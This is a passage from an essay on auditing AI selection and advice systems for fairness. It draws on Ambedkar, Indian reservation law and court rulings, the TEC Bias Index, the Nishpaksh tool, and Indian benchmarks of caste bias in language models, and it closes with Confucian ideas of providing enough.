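His examples from employment show how a selection rate can mislead. Textile mills kept Dalits out of weaving. Dalits faced no competition for sanitation work because nobody else wanted it, but other Hindus held the better-paid supervisory posts. An auditor who compared selection rates for sanitation jobs would find a strong bias in favour of Dalits. To detect the injustice, she would also have to consider pay and rank.

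In a speech he wrote for a society of Hindu reformers in 1936, Ambedkar argued more generally that what a person can achieve depends on physical heredity, social inheritance (such as upbringing, education and family wealth) and effort. He accepted that it may be just to treat people unequally when their efforts are unequal. But if the first two factors also affect the result, he argued, an employer who tries to select the able will actually select the privileged. A society that wants the most from its members should therefore make them as equal as possible at the start. The ranking on the training course probably reflects all three factors.

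He also made the practical argument that a politician deals with too many people to weigh each one's needs and capacities, and so must follow a rough rule and treat everyone alike. Predictive models weaken this argument because they make it easy to sort individuals, though not necessarily accurately. The argument also fits badly with reservation, which requires the state to classify people. The argument about privilege is a much better defence of reservation.

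### Fraternity and the difference from Rawls

Ambedkar's ideal society rested on liberty, equality and fraternity. By fraternity he meant that people share interests, mix freely and respect one another. He thought caste had made this impossible, and that other kinds of justice failed as a result. In his view, Hindus gave charity only within their own caste and could not recognise ability in anyone outside it. His claim is sweeping, but the problem is real for principles of need and desert, because somebody must judge who is needy or deserving, and a person who cares only about his own caste will judge badly.

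Laws alone could not create fraternity. Ambedkar thought the real remedy was marriage between castes, which required Hindus to stop believing in the scriptures that made caste sacred.

In *Collected Works of Babasaheb Ambedkar*, Ambedkar said he had taken his three ideals from the Buddha, who gave fraternity the highest place, and not from the French Revolution. His description of democracy as a way of living together closely follows that of the American philosopher John Dewey, who had taught him at Columbia University, so calling his theory simply "non-Western" would leave out part of its history.

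Sambasivan and colleagues contrast Ambedkar with Rawls. Rawls asks which principles free and equal people would choose for a society that mostly obeys them, while Ambedkar starts from a society whose members do not accept one another as equals and asks what keeps it that way. They also disagree about native talent, which Rawls's equality of opportunity allows to affect people's chances. Ambedkar includes physical heredity among the differences that society should offset as far as possible.

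Rawls can answer the objection that his difference principle misses what is worst about caste. A society could raise the incomes of Dalits as far as possible while other castes still refused to eat with them, but his theory puts basic liberties and fair opportunity before that principle and counts the social conditions for self-respect among the goods that matter. He also describes the difference principle as an expression of fraternity. He and Ambedkar still disagree about whether fraternity must come first. Rawls thinks citizens express fraternity by keeping to fair terms of distribution, while Ambedkar doubted that people without fraternity would keep to such terms at all.

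### The constitutional rule

Ambedkar defended reservation in the Constituent Assembly of India (1948), which wrote the constitution. He told members that the draft had to reconcile three views. Some wanted equality of opportunity for every citizen, some inferred from this that there should be no reservations, and many insisted on places for communities that had so far been shut out of government. His solution was to allow reservation for "backward" classes, but only for a minority of posts. If the state reserved 70 percent of posts and left 30 percent open, he argued, nobody could say that equality of opportunity still existed.

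Another member, T. T. Krishnamachari, objected that "backward" was too vague, and that if it meant illiterate, it would cover 80 percent of the population. Ambedkar replied that governments would decide which communities were backward and that courts could intervene if they reserved too much. The courts have been defining the limits ever since.

Aygün and Turhan give the current national shares:

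| Category | Share of places | Who can use them |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled Castes | 15% | Members of listed Dalit castes |
| Scheduled Tribes | 7.5% | Members of listed tribes |
| Other Backward Classes | 27% | Members of other listed groups, except the better-off |
| Economically Weaker Sections | 10% | Poorer people outside the three categories above |
| Open | 40.5% | Everyone |

The Other Backward Classes are mostly Shudra castes. The Mandal Commission, which the government set up in 1979, estimated from the 1931 census that they made up 52 percent of the population. It recommended reserving 27 percent of places for them. Together with the places for Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, the total came to 49.5 percent.

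In *Indra Sawhney v. Union of India* (1992), the Supreme Court upheld the 27 percent reservation for the Other Backward Classes and held that reservations should not exceed 50 percent except in extraordinary situations. It also required the government to exclude better-off members of these classes, whom Indian lawyers call the "creamy layer". The Court applied the same exclusion to college admissions in *Ashoka Kumar Thakur* (2008), a judgment that *How to De-reserve Reserves* (Aygün and Turhan, 2021) quotes.

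A constitutional amendment in 2019 added the 10 percent for the economically weaker, which raised the total to 59.5 percent. In *Janhit Abhiyan v. Union of India* (2022), the Supreme Court upheld the amendment by three votes to two. The amendment introduced need as a criterion, with an income limit of 800,000 rupees a year, but only for people without caste-based reservations, so a poor Dalit cannot use these places. *Minimalist Market Design* (Sönmez, 2023) describes this exclusion as highly controversial.

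In *State of Punjab v. Davinder Singh* (2024), the Court held by six votes to one that states may divide the Scheduled Castes into sub-groups and reserve places for those that have benefited least, provided they have evidence to justify the division. An earlier judgment had treated the Scheduled Castes as a single class. The new judgment is closer to Ambedkar's view that castes are ranked at every level of the hierarchy, including among Dalits.

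### Which places to fill first

Who gets in depends on how reserved places are filled as well as on what share of places is reserved. Suppose a Dalit applicant scores high enough to win an open place. If she takes the open place, a reserved one remains for another Dalit. If she takes a reserved place, it goes to someone who would have been admitted without it.

In *Indra Sawhney*, the Supreme Court held that caste-based reservations, which it called "vertical", must work in the first way. They are "over and above" whatever places members of the group win in open competition. Aygün and Turhan turn the legal requirements into a simple procedure:

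1. Rank all applicants by score and fill the open places from the top, whatever category people belong to.
2. For each reserved category, rank its remaining members by score and fill its places from the top.

The alternative is a minimum guarantee, which fills the reserved places first. The group gets at least a certain number of places, and any that its members would have won anyway count toward that number.

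Sönmez gives an example with 100 men and 100 women, with each group's scores spread evenly from 1 to 100. There are 100 positions, 30 of them reserved for women. If the employer fills the 70 open positions first, they go to the 35 men and 35 women with scores of 66 or more. Women with scores from 36 to 65 then take the reserved positions, so women end up with 65 positions. If the employer fills the reserved positions first, they go to the 30 women with the highest scores. Men then win most of the open positions, and the employer ends up with 50 men and 50 women, the same as with no reservation.

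Umut Dur, Sönmez and their co-authors proved that, with one protected group, the minimum guarantee admits the fewest protected applicants of any order of filling places, and the over-and-above rule admits the most. Any other order admits every protected applicant who would get in under the minimum guarantee, and none who would be rejected under the over-and-above rule.

The order in which reserved and open places are filled can cancel the effect of a reservation policy. Boston's public schools reserved half their places for children who lived nearby. From 2005 to 2013, if a child qualified for both a reserved and an open place, the software considered the child for the reserved place first. Sönmez and his colleagues found that the results were almost the same as if the city had given local children no priority. Officials and parents had argued over the 50 percent share for years without realising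 that the order mattered.

### Three reserved places on the training course

Suppose the agency reserves three of its ten places for group B. Under the over-and-above rule, the seven open places go to applicants 1 to 7, including applicant 5, who belongs to group B. The reserved places go to the next three members of group B, applicants 9, 12 and 14. Under a minimum guarantee, the reserved places go to applicants 5, 9 and 12, and the open places go to applicants 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8.

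| | Top-ten rule | Minimum guarantee | Over and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants admitted | 1 to 10 | 1 to 9, 12 | 1 to 7, 9, 12, 14 |
| Selection rate, group A | 8/12 | 7/12 | 6/12 |
| Selection rate, group B | 2/8 | 3/8 | 4/8 |
| Selection-rate ratio | 0.375 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Would complete the course | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Below the poverty line | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The two reservation rules differ in only one admission. The over-and-above rule admits applicant 14, while the minimum guarantee admits applicant 8. Both applicants are poor and would finish, so the only relevant differences are that applicant 14 belongs to group B and applicant 8 has the higher rank.

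The over-and-above rule satisfies demographic parity here only by coincidence. It would give group B 3/8 with two reserved places and 5/8 with four. Parity would also fail if applicant 5 had ranked eighth, because she would have needed a reserved place and group B would have had three places instead of four.

Reservation fixes a number of places, however many people apply, and does not aim at equal selection rates. If eight more members of group B applied and all ranked below 20, the same ten people would get in, but group B's selection rate would drop from 4/8 to 4/16. An auditor using the 0.8 threshold would then object to a selection that followed the Indian rule exactly.

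### Guarantees for women and disabled people

India also has "horizontal" reservations for groups such as women and disabled people. These work as minimum guarantees within each vertical category, including the open one. If the law guarantees women 30 percent of the open places, women who win open places on their scores count towards the 30 percent.

For 25 years, the Supreme Court required a faulty procedure for combining the two kinds of reservation, which dated from *Anil Kumar Gupta* (1995). If too few women had won open places, officials replaced the lowest-scoring men, but only with women from outside the reserved categories. A Dalit woman could therefore lose an open place to a woman with a lower score.

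Sönmez works through a case with 360 open places, of which at least 150 must go to women, and 60 places for a reserved category. Under the Court's procedure, women from outside the reserved category got in with scores as low as 30, while women from the reserved category needed 51.

Economists call the complaint of the rejected women "justified envy". An applicant has justified envy towards another if four conditions hold:

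- Both are eligible for the same category of place.
- The other person has such a place, and the applicant has no place at all.
- The applicant has the higher score.
- Giving the place to the other person does not help to meet a horizontal guarantee.

If all four hold, neither merit nor any reservation can explain the result.

A case from Rajasthan shows how strange the old procedure was. In 2013 a woman outside the reserved categories complained that eight women from the Other Backward Classes had taken open places guaranteed to women. She ranked 184th, while the lowest of the eight ranked 125th. The Supreme Court's procedure supported her claim, but the state's High Court dismissed the case, stressing her lower rank.

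In 2019, Sönmez and Bumin Yenmez proposed a correction that fills the open places first. Women from every category compete for the open places guaranteed to women, and the remaining open places are filled by score. The same steps are then repeated within each reserved category. In Sönmez's example, this lowers the cutoff for women in the reserved category from 51 to 41 and raises it for other women from 30 to 50. The Supreme Court adopted this correction in *Saurav Yadav* (2020). It held that a reserved candidate may sometimes be selected ahead of a higher-scoring general candidate, but that nobody may take an open place ahead of a higher-scoring reserved candidate unless a permissible reservation accounts for it.

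### When guarantees overlap

Horizontal groups can overlap, since a disabled woman belongs to two of them. Suppose an office has two places and must give at least one to a woman and at least one to a disabled person. Four people apply, listed here in order of score: Arun, a man without a disability; Bina, a disabled woman; Chitra, a woman without a disability; and Dev, a disabled man.

If Bina counts towards both guarantees, the office can admit her and Arun. If Bina does not apply, the office must admit Chitra and Dev, and it rejects Arun despite Arun having the highest score. So Arun's chances improve when a strong competitor applies. This breaks what economists call the substitutes property, under which an office that rejects an applicant should still reject that applicant when more people apply.

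Now suppose there is a second office that has one place and takes the highest scorer. Bina prefers the second office, Arun prefers the first, and Chitra and Dev apply only to the first. If Bina takes the place at the second office, the first must admit Chitra and Dev. Arun then applies to the second office and displaces Bina. She goes to the first office, which can now admit Arun too. When he moves there, the second office has a vacancy and Bina wants to go back. No arrangement is stable, because each one leaves some applicant and some office that would both prefer a change.

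Aygün and Turhan prove that this is a general problem. Suppose two groups overlap, neither contains the other, some applicants belong to neither, and people count towards every guarantee they qualify for. Then in some cases no rule can meet the guarantees, avoid giving up merit unnecessarily and satisfy the substitutes property all at once. Some cases with two institutions also have no stable arrangement. Overlap does not always cause these failures, but no algorithm can rule them out. This conflict can arise even if the scores are perfect, unlike the one between predictive parity and equal error rates.

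The problem disappears when one group lies inside the other. Indian law reserves 4 percent of places for disabled people, including 1 percent for people who are blind or have low vision. Aygün and Turhan's procedure meets the guarantee for the smallest group first, then moves to the larger groups that contain it. People admitted at one step count towards the later guarantees, and any remaining places are filled by score. They prove that any other selection that meets the guarantees is worse on merit. If the admitted applicants in both selections are ranked by score and compared rank by rank, the other selection never has the higher score and has a lower one at least once.

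An office could instead count each person towards only one guarantee. It would then admit Bina and Chitra, and reject Arun whether or not Bina applied. This helps more members of the protected groups but gives up some merit. Out of 100 places, the 4 percent reserved for disabled people would also become at least five places, because a blind applicant's place would no longer count towards the four. Indian law has no general rule on which way to count, and officials have used both.

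### What a reservation-based audit would measure

An auditor could use these rules to examine an AI system that ranks applicants for jobs or courses. She would first check whether the reserved places went to people who needed them. To do this, she can count the admitted members of a group who ranked too low for an open place, and divide by the number of places reserved for that group. The training course has seven open places, so she would count the members of group B admitted from rank 8 or below. The result is 1/3 under the top-ten rule, 2/3 under the minimum guarantee and 3/3 under the over-and-above rule.

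She should also check that there are no cases of justified envy. This test would not replace the first, because both reservation rules pass it on the training course. Under each rule, everyone admitted to a category of place outranks everyone who was eligible for that category but left out. The test would detect an agency that gave a reserved place to applicant 16 while rejecting applicant 12.

Because of graded inequality, the auditor should break down the results within each category. Suppose group B consists of two castes, and applicants 5, 9, 12 and 14 belong to the better-educated one. The over-and-above rule then admits all four applicants from that caste and none of the four from the other. If the agency set aside one of the three reserved places for the second caste, as *Davinder Singh* permits, applicant 16 would replace applicant 14 and nine people would still finish. The auditor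 should also report the level of the posts, or she could mistake a concentration of Dalits in the worst jobs for success.

None of this would show whether the score itself is fair. The procedure takes the ranking within each category as given, so a model with a caste bias, which researchers have found in some AI systems, could still place the wrong people at the top of each list. The auditor would need to compare scores with later results, much as the common measures do.

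Fraternity is harder to measure because it concerns how people treat one another after admission. A college could fill every reserved place and still fail Ambedkar's test. Surveys can help measure fraternity. In a survey at one of the Indian Institutes of Technology, described by Aygün and Turhan, 21 percent of students from Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes found their fellow students' attitudes hostile, compared with none of the general-category students.

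### Merit

The most common objection is that reservation admits weaker candidates. On the model's ranking this is true by definition, since applicants 12 and 14 replace 8 and 10. But three reserved places do not change the number of people who complete the course, because one person in each pair would finish. With five reserved places, the agency would go further down the list and admit applicants 1 to 5, 9, 12, 14, 16 and 18, of whom only eight would finish. In general, the effect on completions depends on how well scores predict performance near the cut-off and on how many places the agency reserves.

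Ambedkar replied that a score partly measures privilege. Aygün and Turhan note that richer applicants spend more on private coaching, which affects who wins open places. This is a good reason not to treat scores as pure merit, but it does not show how much lower a reserved candidate's score should be. The Supreme Court has tried to limit the difference. According to Aygün and Turhan, in its 2008 judgment the Court asked for a cut-off for the Other Backward Classes no more than ten marks below the general one, and for unfilled college places to revert to general applicants. Places for Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes stay empty if nobody eligible takes them, which is a waste when other people want them.

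### Better-off members

Another worry is that the most fortunate members of a listed group will take most of the benefit, especially among the Other Backward Classes. According to Aygün and Turhan, some of these castes own land and hold influential positions, and many can no longer be considered disadvantaged. The obvious remedy is to exclude better-off members, but its effect can depend on the order in which the agency fills places. Applicant 5, for example, is not poor. Under the over-and-above rule, she wins an open place, so barring her from the reserved ones changes nothing. If the agency fills the reserved places first, barring her gives a place to applicant 14, and the result is the same as under the over-and-above rule.

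The exclusion of better-off members does not apply to Scheduled Castes, although several judges in *Davinder Singh* suggested that it should. The case for applying it to them is weaker if the purpose of reservation is to end social exclusion rather than poverty, because a Dalit engineer may earn a good salary and still find that neighbours will not eat with him. But his children will probably outscore the children of Dalit sanitation workers, so a reservation that ignores income may do little for the people who most need it. Dividing the category by sub-caste only partly solves this, since each sub-caste has richer and poorer members.

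### Fixed identities and colonial beginnings

Reservation also requires people to claim the identities that it is supposed to make less important. The best version of this objection comes from Ambedkar's reply to some Hindu reformers who wanted to keep the four varnas but base them on worth instead of birth. He argued that the old names would keep people thinking in terms of the old hierarchy. Someone could make the same argument about "Scheduled Caste" on an application form.

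The usual answer is that discrimination does not depend on whether the state records caste, and that a state which stopped doing so would only lose the ability to detect discrimination. Indian law also makes disclosure voluntary. Aygün and Turhan report that many eligible people apply as general candidates, some of them to avoid stigma. They cite Véronique Gille's finding that, among equally wealthy members of the Other Backward Classes, those from higher-ranking castes were less likely to apply for reserved places in education. Voluntary disclosure protects people but complicates an audit, because Dalits who do not declare their caste will appear in the data as general applicants. If they tend to have high scores, the auditor will underestimate how well Dalits are doing.

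Some critics object that reservation and its categories have colonial roots, and they are partly right. The British founded special schools for Dalits in 1882, and the Mandal Commission relied on a British census almost 50 years old. But a colonial origin does not show that reservation is unjust, just as an American origin does not discredit the four-fifths rule. Indians debated reservation in their own assembly, and its most important defender came from the group it was meant to help. The age of the census is the more serious problem. A commission that sets shares from old figures may misjudge a group's size and its remaining disadvantage, and an auditor who checks places against those shares will repeat the mistake.

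## How Indian standards and tests measure bias in AI

Indian law requires officials to take caste into account when they fill certain places. Indian officials and researchers have begun to write standards and tests for bias in AI, and their work can show whether measurement changes when people outside the West design it. So far it has changed less than critics of the common measures might hope. Most of the Indian standards and tests add caste, religion and region to the characteristics an auditor checks, but still define fairness as equal rates or identical answers.

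### The Telecommunication Engineering Centre's standard

The Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), part of India's Department of Telecommunications, issued a draft standard for assessing the fairness of AI systems in December 2022 and published the standard in 2023. Agarwal, Kumar and Nene (2025), in *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard*, describe how it works. It mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples in tables, such as records of past loans, and it has three steps:

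1. The assessor answers a questionnaire about possible sources of bias in the data, the model and the conditions of use. The answers put the system at high, medium or low risk.
2. She chooses fairness measures that suit the system's purpose and sets a threshold for each.
3. She tests the system in various scenarios for gaps between groups.

The risk level helps to decide how much test data the assessor needs and how large a gap she can accept. This part could work with almost any principle of justice. The second step is more conventional. Agarwal and colleagues give demographic parity and equal opportunity as example measures, both expressed as differences between groups. Their examples of protected attributes are race, gender and age.

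Industry groups mostly worried about cost and flexibility. BSA (2023), an American software lobby, called the draft's approach to scoring too prescriptive and wanted companies to assess themselves. It also objected that regulators in some sectors might demand certificates from outside auditors, which would make the voluntary standard compulsory in practice. The Indian industry association nasscom (2023) argued that fairness varies between sectors and suggested trying the draft on government systems such as Digi Yatra, which uses face recognition to admit air passengers.

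India's general standards body has departed even less from foreign practice. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2025) is a draft that adopts an international report "without deviations". According to its foreword, "International Standard" should be read as "Indian Standard", and Indian standards use a decimal point where the original has a comma. The original, ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), has chapters on equalized odds and demographic parity, among other measures. The draft adds nothing Indian to the measurement of bias, though countries often adopt international standards unchanged, which benefits companies that sell in several countries.

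### The Bias Index

The TEC standard combines several measures into one score, using formulas from Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal (2022), in *Fairness Score and Process Standardization*. For each protected attribute, the assessor calculates a Bias Index:

BI = √[ Σ (Mⱼ − M′ⱼ)² / n ]

Mⱼ is the system's result on measure j, M′ⱼ is the ideal result, and n is the number of measures. The ideal is 0 for a difference between groups and 1 for a ratio, so the index is a kind of average distance from parity. If there are m protected attributes, the overall Fairness Score is

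FS = 1 − √[ Σ BIᵢ² / m ]

A score of 1 means no measured bias, and a score of 0.9 or higher counts as fair. Agarwal and colleagues cite the American four-fifths rule to support allowing some tolerance, although their tolerance is half as large.

Their 2022 paper uses five measures: the difference between the two selection rates, the ratio of those rates, the gap in selection among qualified people, the same gap among unqualified people, and the average of these last two gaps. (They take the first two from the training data when the developer shares it.) Calculating all five from the training course's admissions gives these scores:

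| | Bias Index | Fairness Score |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ten rule | 0.416 | 0.584 |
| Three reserved places, over and above | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Twelve places, perfect prediction | 0.134 | 0.866 |

None of the three counts as fair. Perfect prediction falls short because its selection rates are unequal, and the reservation falls short only because it admits applicant 12, who would drop out. The reservation's good score is also partly luck, since eight more unqualified, low-ranked applicants from group B would lower its Fairness Score to about 0.75 without changing who gets in. The index therefore cannot show whether the agency filled its reserved places correctly.

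Averaging across attributes can also hide serious bias. A system with a Bias Index of 0.3 for caste and 0 for eight other attributes gets a Fairness Score of exactly 0.9, which is a pass. An assessor who reads the separate indexes would notice the caste bias, which is hidden from a customer who sees only the certificate.

Even the inventors of the threshold applied it loosely. They tested their method on American census data, German credit data and an insurer's customer records. They concluded that the credit data had a gender bias and the insurance data had no significant one, although the Bias Index was higher for the insurance data (0.112) than for the credit data (0.104).

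In their 2022 paper, Agarwal and colleagues call for measures that people accept everywhere, rather than a distinctively Indian one, to establish "uniform justice among people around the globe". The lead author worked at TEC, so critics who want fairness measures to reflect local values disagree with at least one of the Indian officials responsible for such measures. The paper leaves open who should decide which attributes to protect, and warns that someone could manipulate the choice to get a favourable result.

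### Nishpaksh and its baseline

*Nishpaksh* (Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal, 2026) presents a web-based tool for carrying out the TEC procedure. The tool's name means "impartial" in Hindi, and the government programme IndiaAI funded the work. Users rate the risk of bias in seven areas, including the data, the model and human oversight, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then choose measures and thresholds, and the tool calculates the results and generates a report for certification.

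Prakash and colleagues argue that foreign tools do not fit Indian regulations or Indian data, where caste, region and economic background can all introduce bias. Yet they validated their tool on COMPAS, an American dataset on reoffending, by comparing white defendants with others and men with women. Their experiment provides no evidence that the tool can find caste bias in Indian records. Sambasivan and colleagues found that such records often leave people out or attribute one person's actions to another, and COMPAS cannot be used to test how these errors affect the tool.

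*Nishpaksh* also redefines M′ⱼ in the Bias Index, from the ideal value of a measure in the 2022 formula to the value that the measure takes for a "baseline fair model". The index therefore gives a system's distance from another model, which may itself be far from parity.

Prakash and colleagues trained three models to predict reoffending. They constrained the baseline to satisfy demographic parity and trained the other two without constraints, one with information about race and the other with information about gender. The first two rows below come from their results, and the other three are derived from their published figures.

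| | "Fair" baseline | Race model | Gender model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in selection rates | 0.187 | 0.106 | −0.287 |
| Gap among qualified people | 0.226 | 0.094 | −0.368 |
| Selection-rate ratio | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Bias Index, measured from the baseline | 0 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Bias Index, measured from parity | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.41 |

The supposedly fair baseline has a larger gap than the race model on every measure in the paper, and all three models fail the 0.8 test. The race model is the least biased of the three when bias is measured as distance from parity. If bias is instead measured as distance from the baseline, the baseline is perfect by definition and the race model is penalized for being closer to parity.

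A mislabelled column might explain these figures, since the paper describes the baseline as close to parity. The paper contains at least one other error, since its figures for equalized odds are exactly half of what its own formula gives. Even if the table were corrected, the score would still depend largely on the choice of baseline, and a developer who used her own product as the baseline would get a Bias Index of 0.

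### Salary advice for different castes

Indian tests of language models have changed the categories far more thoroughly. In *RupeeBias*, Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots give different financial advice to people who differ only in identity. In each of their 39,150 prompts, a technology worker or new graduate asks what salary or pay rise to expect, what counter-offer to make, or what to charge for freelance work. In some of the freelance prompts, the customer's identity varies instead. The prompts use 87 descriptions of identity, including 24 for caste, 30 for region and 12 for religion. The rest cover gender, disability and whether the person comes from a city or a village.

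In the salary questions, for example, Nair and colleagues combined six engineering colleges with three levels of grades to make 18 profiles. They paired each profile with each of the 87 identities, worded the question in three ways, and wrote every version in both English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English that is common online. That makes 87 × 18 × 3 × 2 = 9,396 prompts. Among prompts with the same profile, wording and language, only the identity differs, so a fair model should give the same salary for all of them.

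If Sₐ and S_b are the answers for two identities, the gap between them is

|Sₐ − S_b| / [(Sₐ + S_b) / 2] × 100

If a model suggests 900,000 rupees to one person and 1,100,000 to another, the gap is 20 percent. Across nine models, the average gap was 20.2 percent. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest, at 8.1 percent. Sarvam 105B had the largest, at 37.9 percent, even though an Indian company developed it, so building a model in India evidently does not by itself make it fairer to Indians. About three quarters of Sarvam's pairs of answers differed by more than 10 percent.

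The gap covers all six kinds of identity and ignores which person got the higher number, so it does not mean that the models offered Dalits 20 percent less. In most models, the largest gaps were between cities and villages, with disability usually among the next largest. Because the size of a gap does not show which groups a model favored, Nair and colleagues also measured how consistently each model ranked the identities across prompts, using a statistic that is 0 when the rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. The highest average for any model was 0.344. Sarvam 105B and DeepSeek V3.2 had the largest gaps but the least consistent rankings, which suggests that much of their variation was instability rather than a consistent preference for certain groups. Claude Opus 4.7 had smaller gaps but was the most consistent in Hinglish.

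A user who asks for too little because a model happened to give a low answer is still worse off. But an unstable model and a prejudiced one need different fixes. One way to tell them apart is to add an irrelevant detail to the prompt, such as the user's favourite colour, and see how much the answer changes.

### Indirect signs of caste

*ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) used a control of this kind in a test of stereotypes. It builds on BBQ, a widely used set of questions about short stories designed around American social biases, and takes its caste questions from BharatBBQ, an Indian adaptation of BBQ. Half of the stories do not contain the answer. For example, a story might mention an older and a younger person in a park, followed by a question about which of them has trouble remembering things. The correct answer is "unknown", and a model that picks the older person has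 relied on a stereotype. The other stories do contain the answer, so researchers can see whether a stereotype overrides it.

Many models have learned to avoid stereotypes when a prompt names a group. Vedula and colleagues replaced the group names with cues such as "wears Janeu", a sacred thread associated with Brahmins. Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer when a prompt called someone Muslim or named him Mohammed, but gave a stereotyped answer when the prompt said he prayed five times a day. The control version used details without social meaning, such as owning a blue pen.

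The researchers showed 140 candidate cues to 110 annotators to check that people recognised them, and kept the 60 on which the annotators substantially agreed. Only ten annotators, all in India, judged the caste cues, a small group for a country where the signs of caste differ by region. No cue for race passed the check, so the test covers caste but not race, the category that dominates American research.

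When the story did not contain the answer, open-weight models showed over six times as much bias with cues as with named groups. Caste produced the most severe bias of the six characteristics tested, and gender the least. Showing the models examples of good answers reduced their implicit bias by 79 percent, but even then the bias for caste was four times that for any other characteristic. A developer who tested only for gender bias could easily conclude that the problem was nearly solved. These results are the best evidence that changing a test's categories matters, even if the rest of the test stays the same.

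*IndiCASA* (2025) uses pairs of sentences that express or contradict a stereotype about caste, gender, religion, disability or economic status, and checks which kind a model's own sentences resemble. The aim is again for the model not to favour the stereotype.

The AMBEDKAR method (2025) draws more directly on Indian political thought. While one language model writes, a second checks the text against principles from Articles 14 to 17 of India's constitution, which promise equality before the law, forbid discrimination and abolish untouchability. However, Article 16 also permits reservation in public employment. A method that makes text less prejudiced applies the ban on discrimination, but it does not help decide when caste should affect who gets a government job.

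### New categories and new principles

An auditor can change which groups she compares without changing her standard of fairness. For example, she can compare castes instead of races and still use demographic parity. But if she checks whether reserved places went to people who needed them, she has replaced demographic parity with a different principle of fairness.

By this test, the salary prompts and ImplicitBBQ change the categories but keep the principle. The TEC index may not even change the categories, because an assessor can use it with race and gender alone.

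The difference matters in practice when the law itself distinguishes between castes. An auditor might test admissions the way the salary test does, by changing one applicant's group at a time and expecting the decision to stay the same. The top-ten rule passes because it uses only the ranking. Under the over-and-above rule with three reserved places, changing the group alters the result for seven of the twenty applicants, those ranked 8 to 14. Applicant 14, for instance, gets a reserved place as a member of group B but would get no place as a member of group A. The auditor would therefore report widespread bias in the rule that follows Indian law and none in the top-ten rule, which gives group B two places.

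The same problem could arise with a chatbot. If a student asks which public colleges are likely to admit her, the correct answer may depend on her category, because reserved and open places have different cut-offs. A model that gave a Dalit student and a Brahmin student the same answer could mislead one of them and still pass a test that required identical answers.

Nair and colleagues have a good defence, because they tested only pay and prices in the technology sector. Reservation covers public jobs and college places, but the employers in their prompts, such as Flipkart and Google India, are private companies. Reservation also affects who gets a post, not what it pays, so even its strongest supporters would want a chatbot to suggest the same salary to a Dalit engineer as to anyone else with the same record.

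The defence is weaker for questions about what salary to expect. Nair and colleagues cite research showing that caste pay gaps remain after accounting for education and experience. If so, an accurate forecast for a Dalit graduate would be lower, and a test that requires identical forecasts penalises accuracy. Nair and colleagues also point out that a low forecast can lead people to ask for and accept less, which is a good reason to give everyone the same advice in a negotiation. But a graduate deciding how large a loan she can repay might be better served by the accurate forecast, with an explanation of why it is low.

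ImplicitBBQ is easier to defend, at least for the questions whose correct answer is "unknown". If nothing in a story shows who is forgetful, for example, a model that guesses from a person's caste makes an error whether one believes in merit, need or reservation, so it would be odd to call the requirement to answer "unknown" Western.

An index that treats equal rates as the ideal will penalise a lawful reservation whenever the rates differ. TEC's officials could reply that assessors choose the measures, so an assessor of a public university can choose ones that fit reservation. This reply has some support, because according to the 2022 paper a system may fail some definitions of fairness and still be fair. However, the published examples all use the common measures.

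The baseline in Nishpaksh is a weakness when the developer can choose it freely, but a regulator could require it to be the selection that Indian law prescribes for the same applicants. With the over-and-above selection as the baseline and the five measures from 2022, the reservation would have a Bias Index of 0 and the top-ten rule would have one of about 0.48. This requirement would change the principle as well as the categories, but it would not be enough, because the index uses only rates. If the agency gave applicant 12's place to applicant 18, who also belongs to group B and also would not finish, the index would remain at 0. The auditor would therefore also have to check for justified envy.

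## Confucian and Islamic duties to provide enough

Neither caste-based reservation nor the common measures take poverty into account, and no rule so far that uses them admits more than three of the nine poor applicants to the training course. Confucian and Islamic writers would start with these nine, because both traditions hold that a ruler or a rich neighbour has a duty to provide for people who lack enough. The two traditions differ over who has this duty and whom to help first.

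### Land and livelihood in the Mencius

Mencius was a Confucian teacher of the fourth century BCE who travelled between Chinese courts in a period of constant war, trying to persuade kings to govern humanely. His followers recorded the conversations in the *Mencius*. In Eno's (2016) translation, he tells one king that common people cannot keep a "constant heart" without "constant means". He argues that people with no secure livelihood turn to crime, and that a ruler who then punishes them has set a trap for them. The ruler should therefore ensure that every household can support its parents, wives and children, eat its fill in good years and escape starvation in bad ones.

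To provide enough, Mencius wanted mulberry trees on every homestead of five mu (a mu was a little under a fifth of an acre), so that people over fifty could wear silk, and enough livestock for people over seventy to eat meat. A field of a hundred mu would keep a family of eight from hunger, as long as officials did not call the men away in the growing season. He said that a king who keeps his storehouses shut in a famine and blames the weather is like a man who stabs somebody and blames the spear.

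Mencius also cared how the state raised its revenue. In *Teng Wen Gong I*, as translated by Legge, he recommends dividing a square of 900 mu into nine equal fields. Eight families each farm one field for themselves and work the central field together for the state. He quotes a critic of the alternative, a fixed tax based on the average harvest over several years. Suppose a family's field normally yields 100 measures of grain and the tax is 10. If drought cuts the harvest to 40, the family still owes 10, a quarter of its harvest. Under the nine-field system, the drought reduces the state's crop too, and the family keeps all 40.

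Mencius was not an egalitarian, despite the equal fields. Officials received extra land for sacrifices, and when a rival school argued that a good prince should grow his own food, Mencius replied that governing and farming were separate jobs.

A famous line in the Analects, the record of Confucius's teaching, seems to go further than a duty to provide enough, but it is weak support for equal selection rates or any other formula. *A Complex Confucian Conception of Distributive Justice* (Jin, 2022) quotes Arthur Waley's translation, in which a ruler does not worry that his people are poor "but only lest what they have should be ill-apportioned". In other translations, the worry is about "inequality". The Chinese word, jun, can mean "equal", but a common explanation is that each person should get a proper share. Confucius was criticising two disciples whose master planned to seize a neighbouring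 territory, so he had little reason to set out a rule for dividing wealth. Jin infers only that rulers are responsible for distributing benefits appropriately, and concedes that Confucius said little about what a just distribution would look like.

### Enough for everyone, then merit

The political theorist Joseph Chan, in *Making Sense of Confucian Justice*, finds three principles in the classical texts:

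1. The government should give first consideration to destitute people who have no family to turn to. Mencius names four groups: widowers, widows, orphans and old people without children.
2. Everyone should have enough to live a good life.
3. Above that level, people should receive offices and rewards according to merit.

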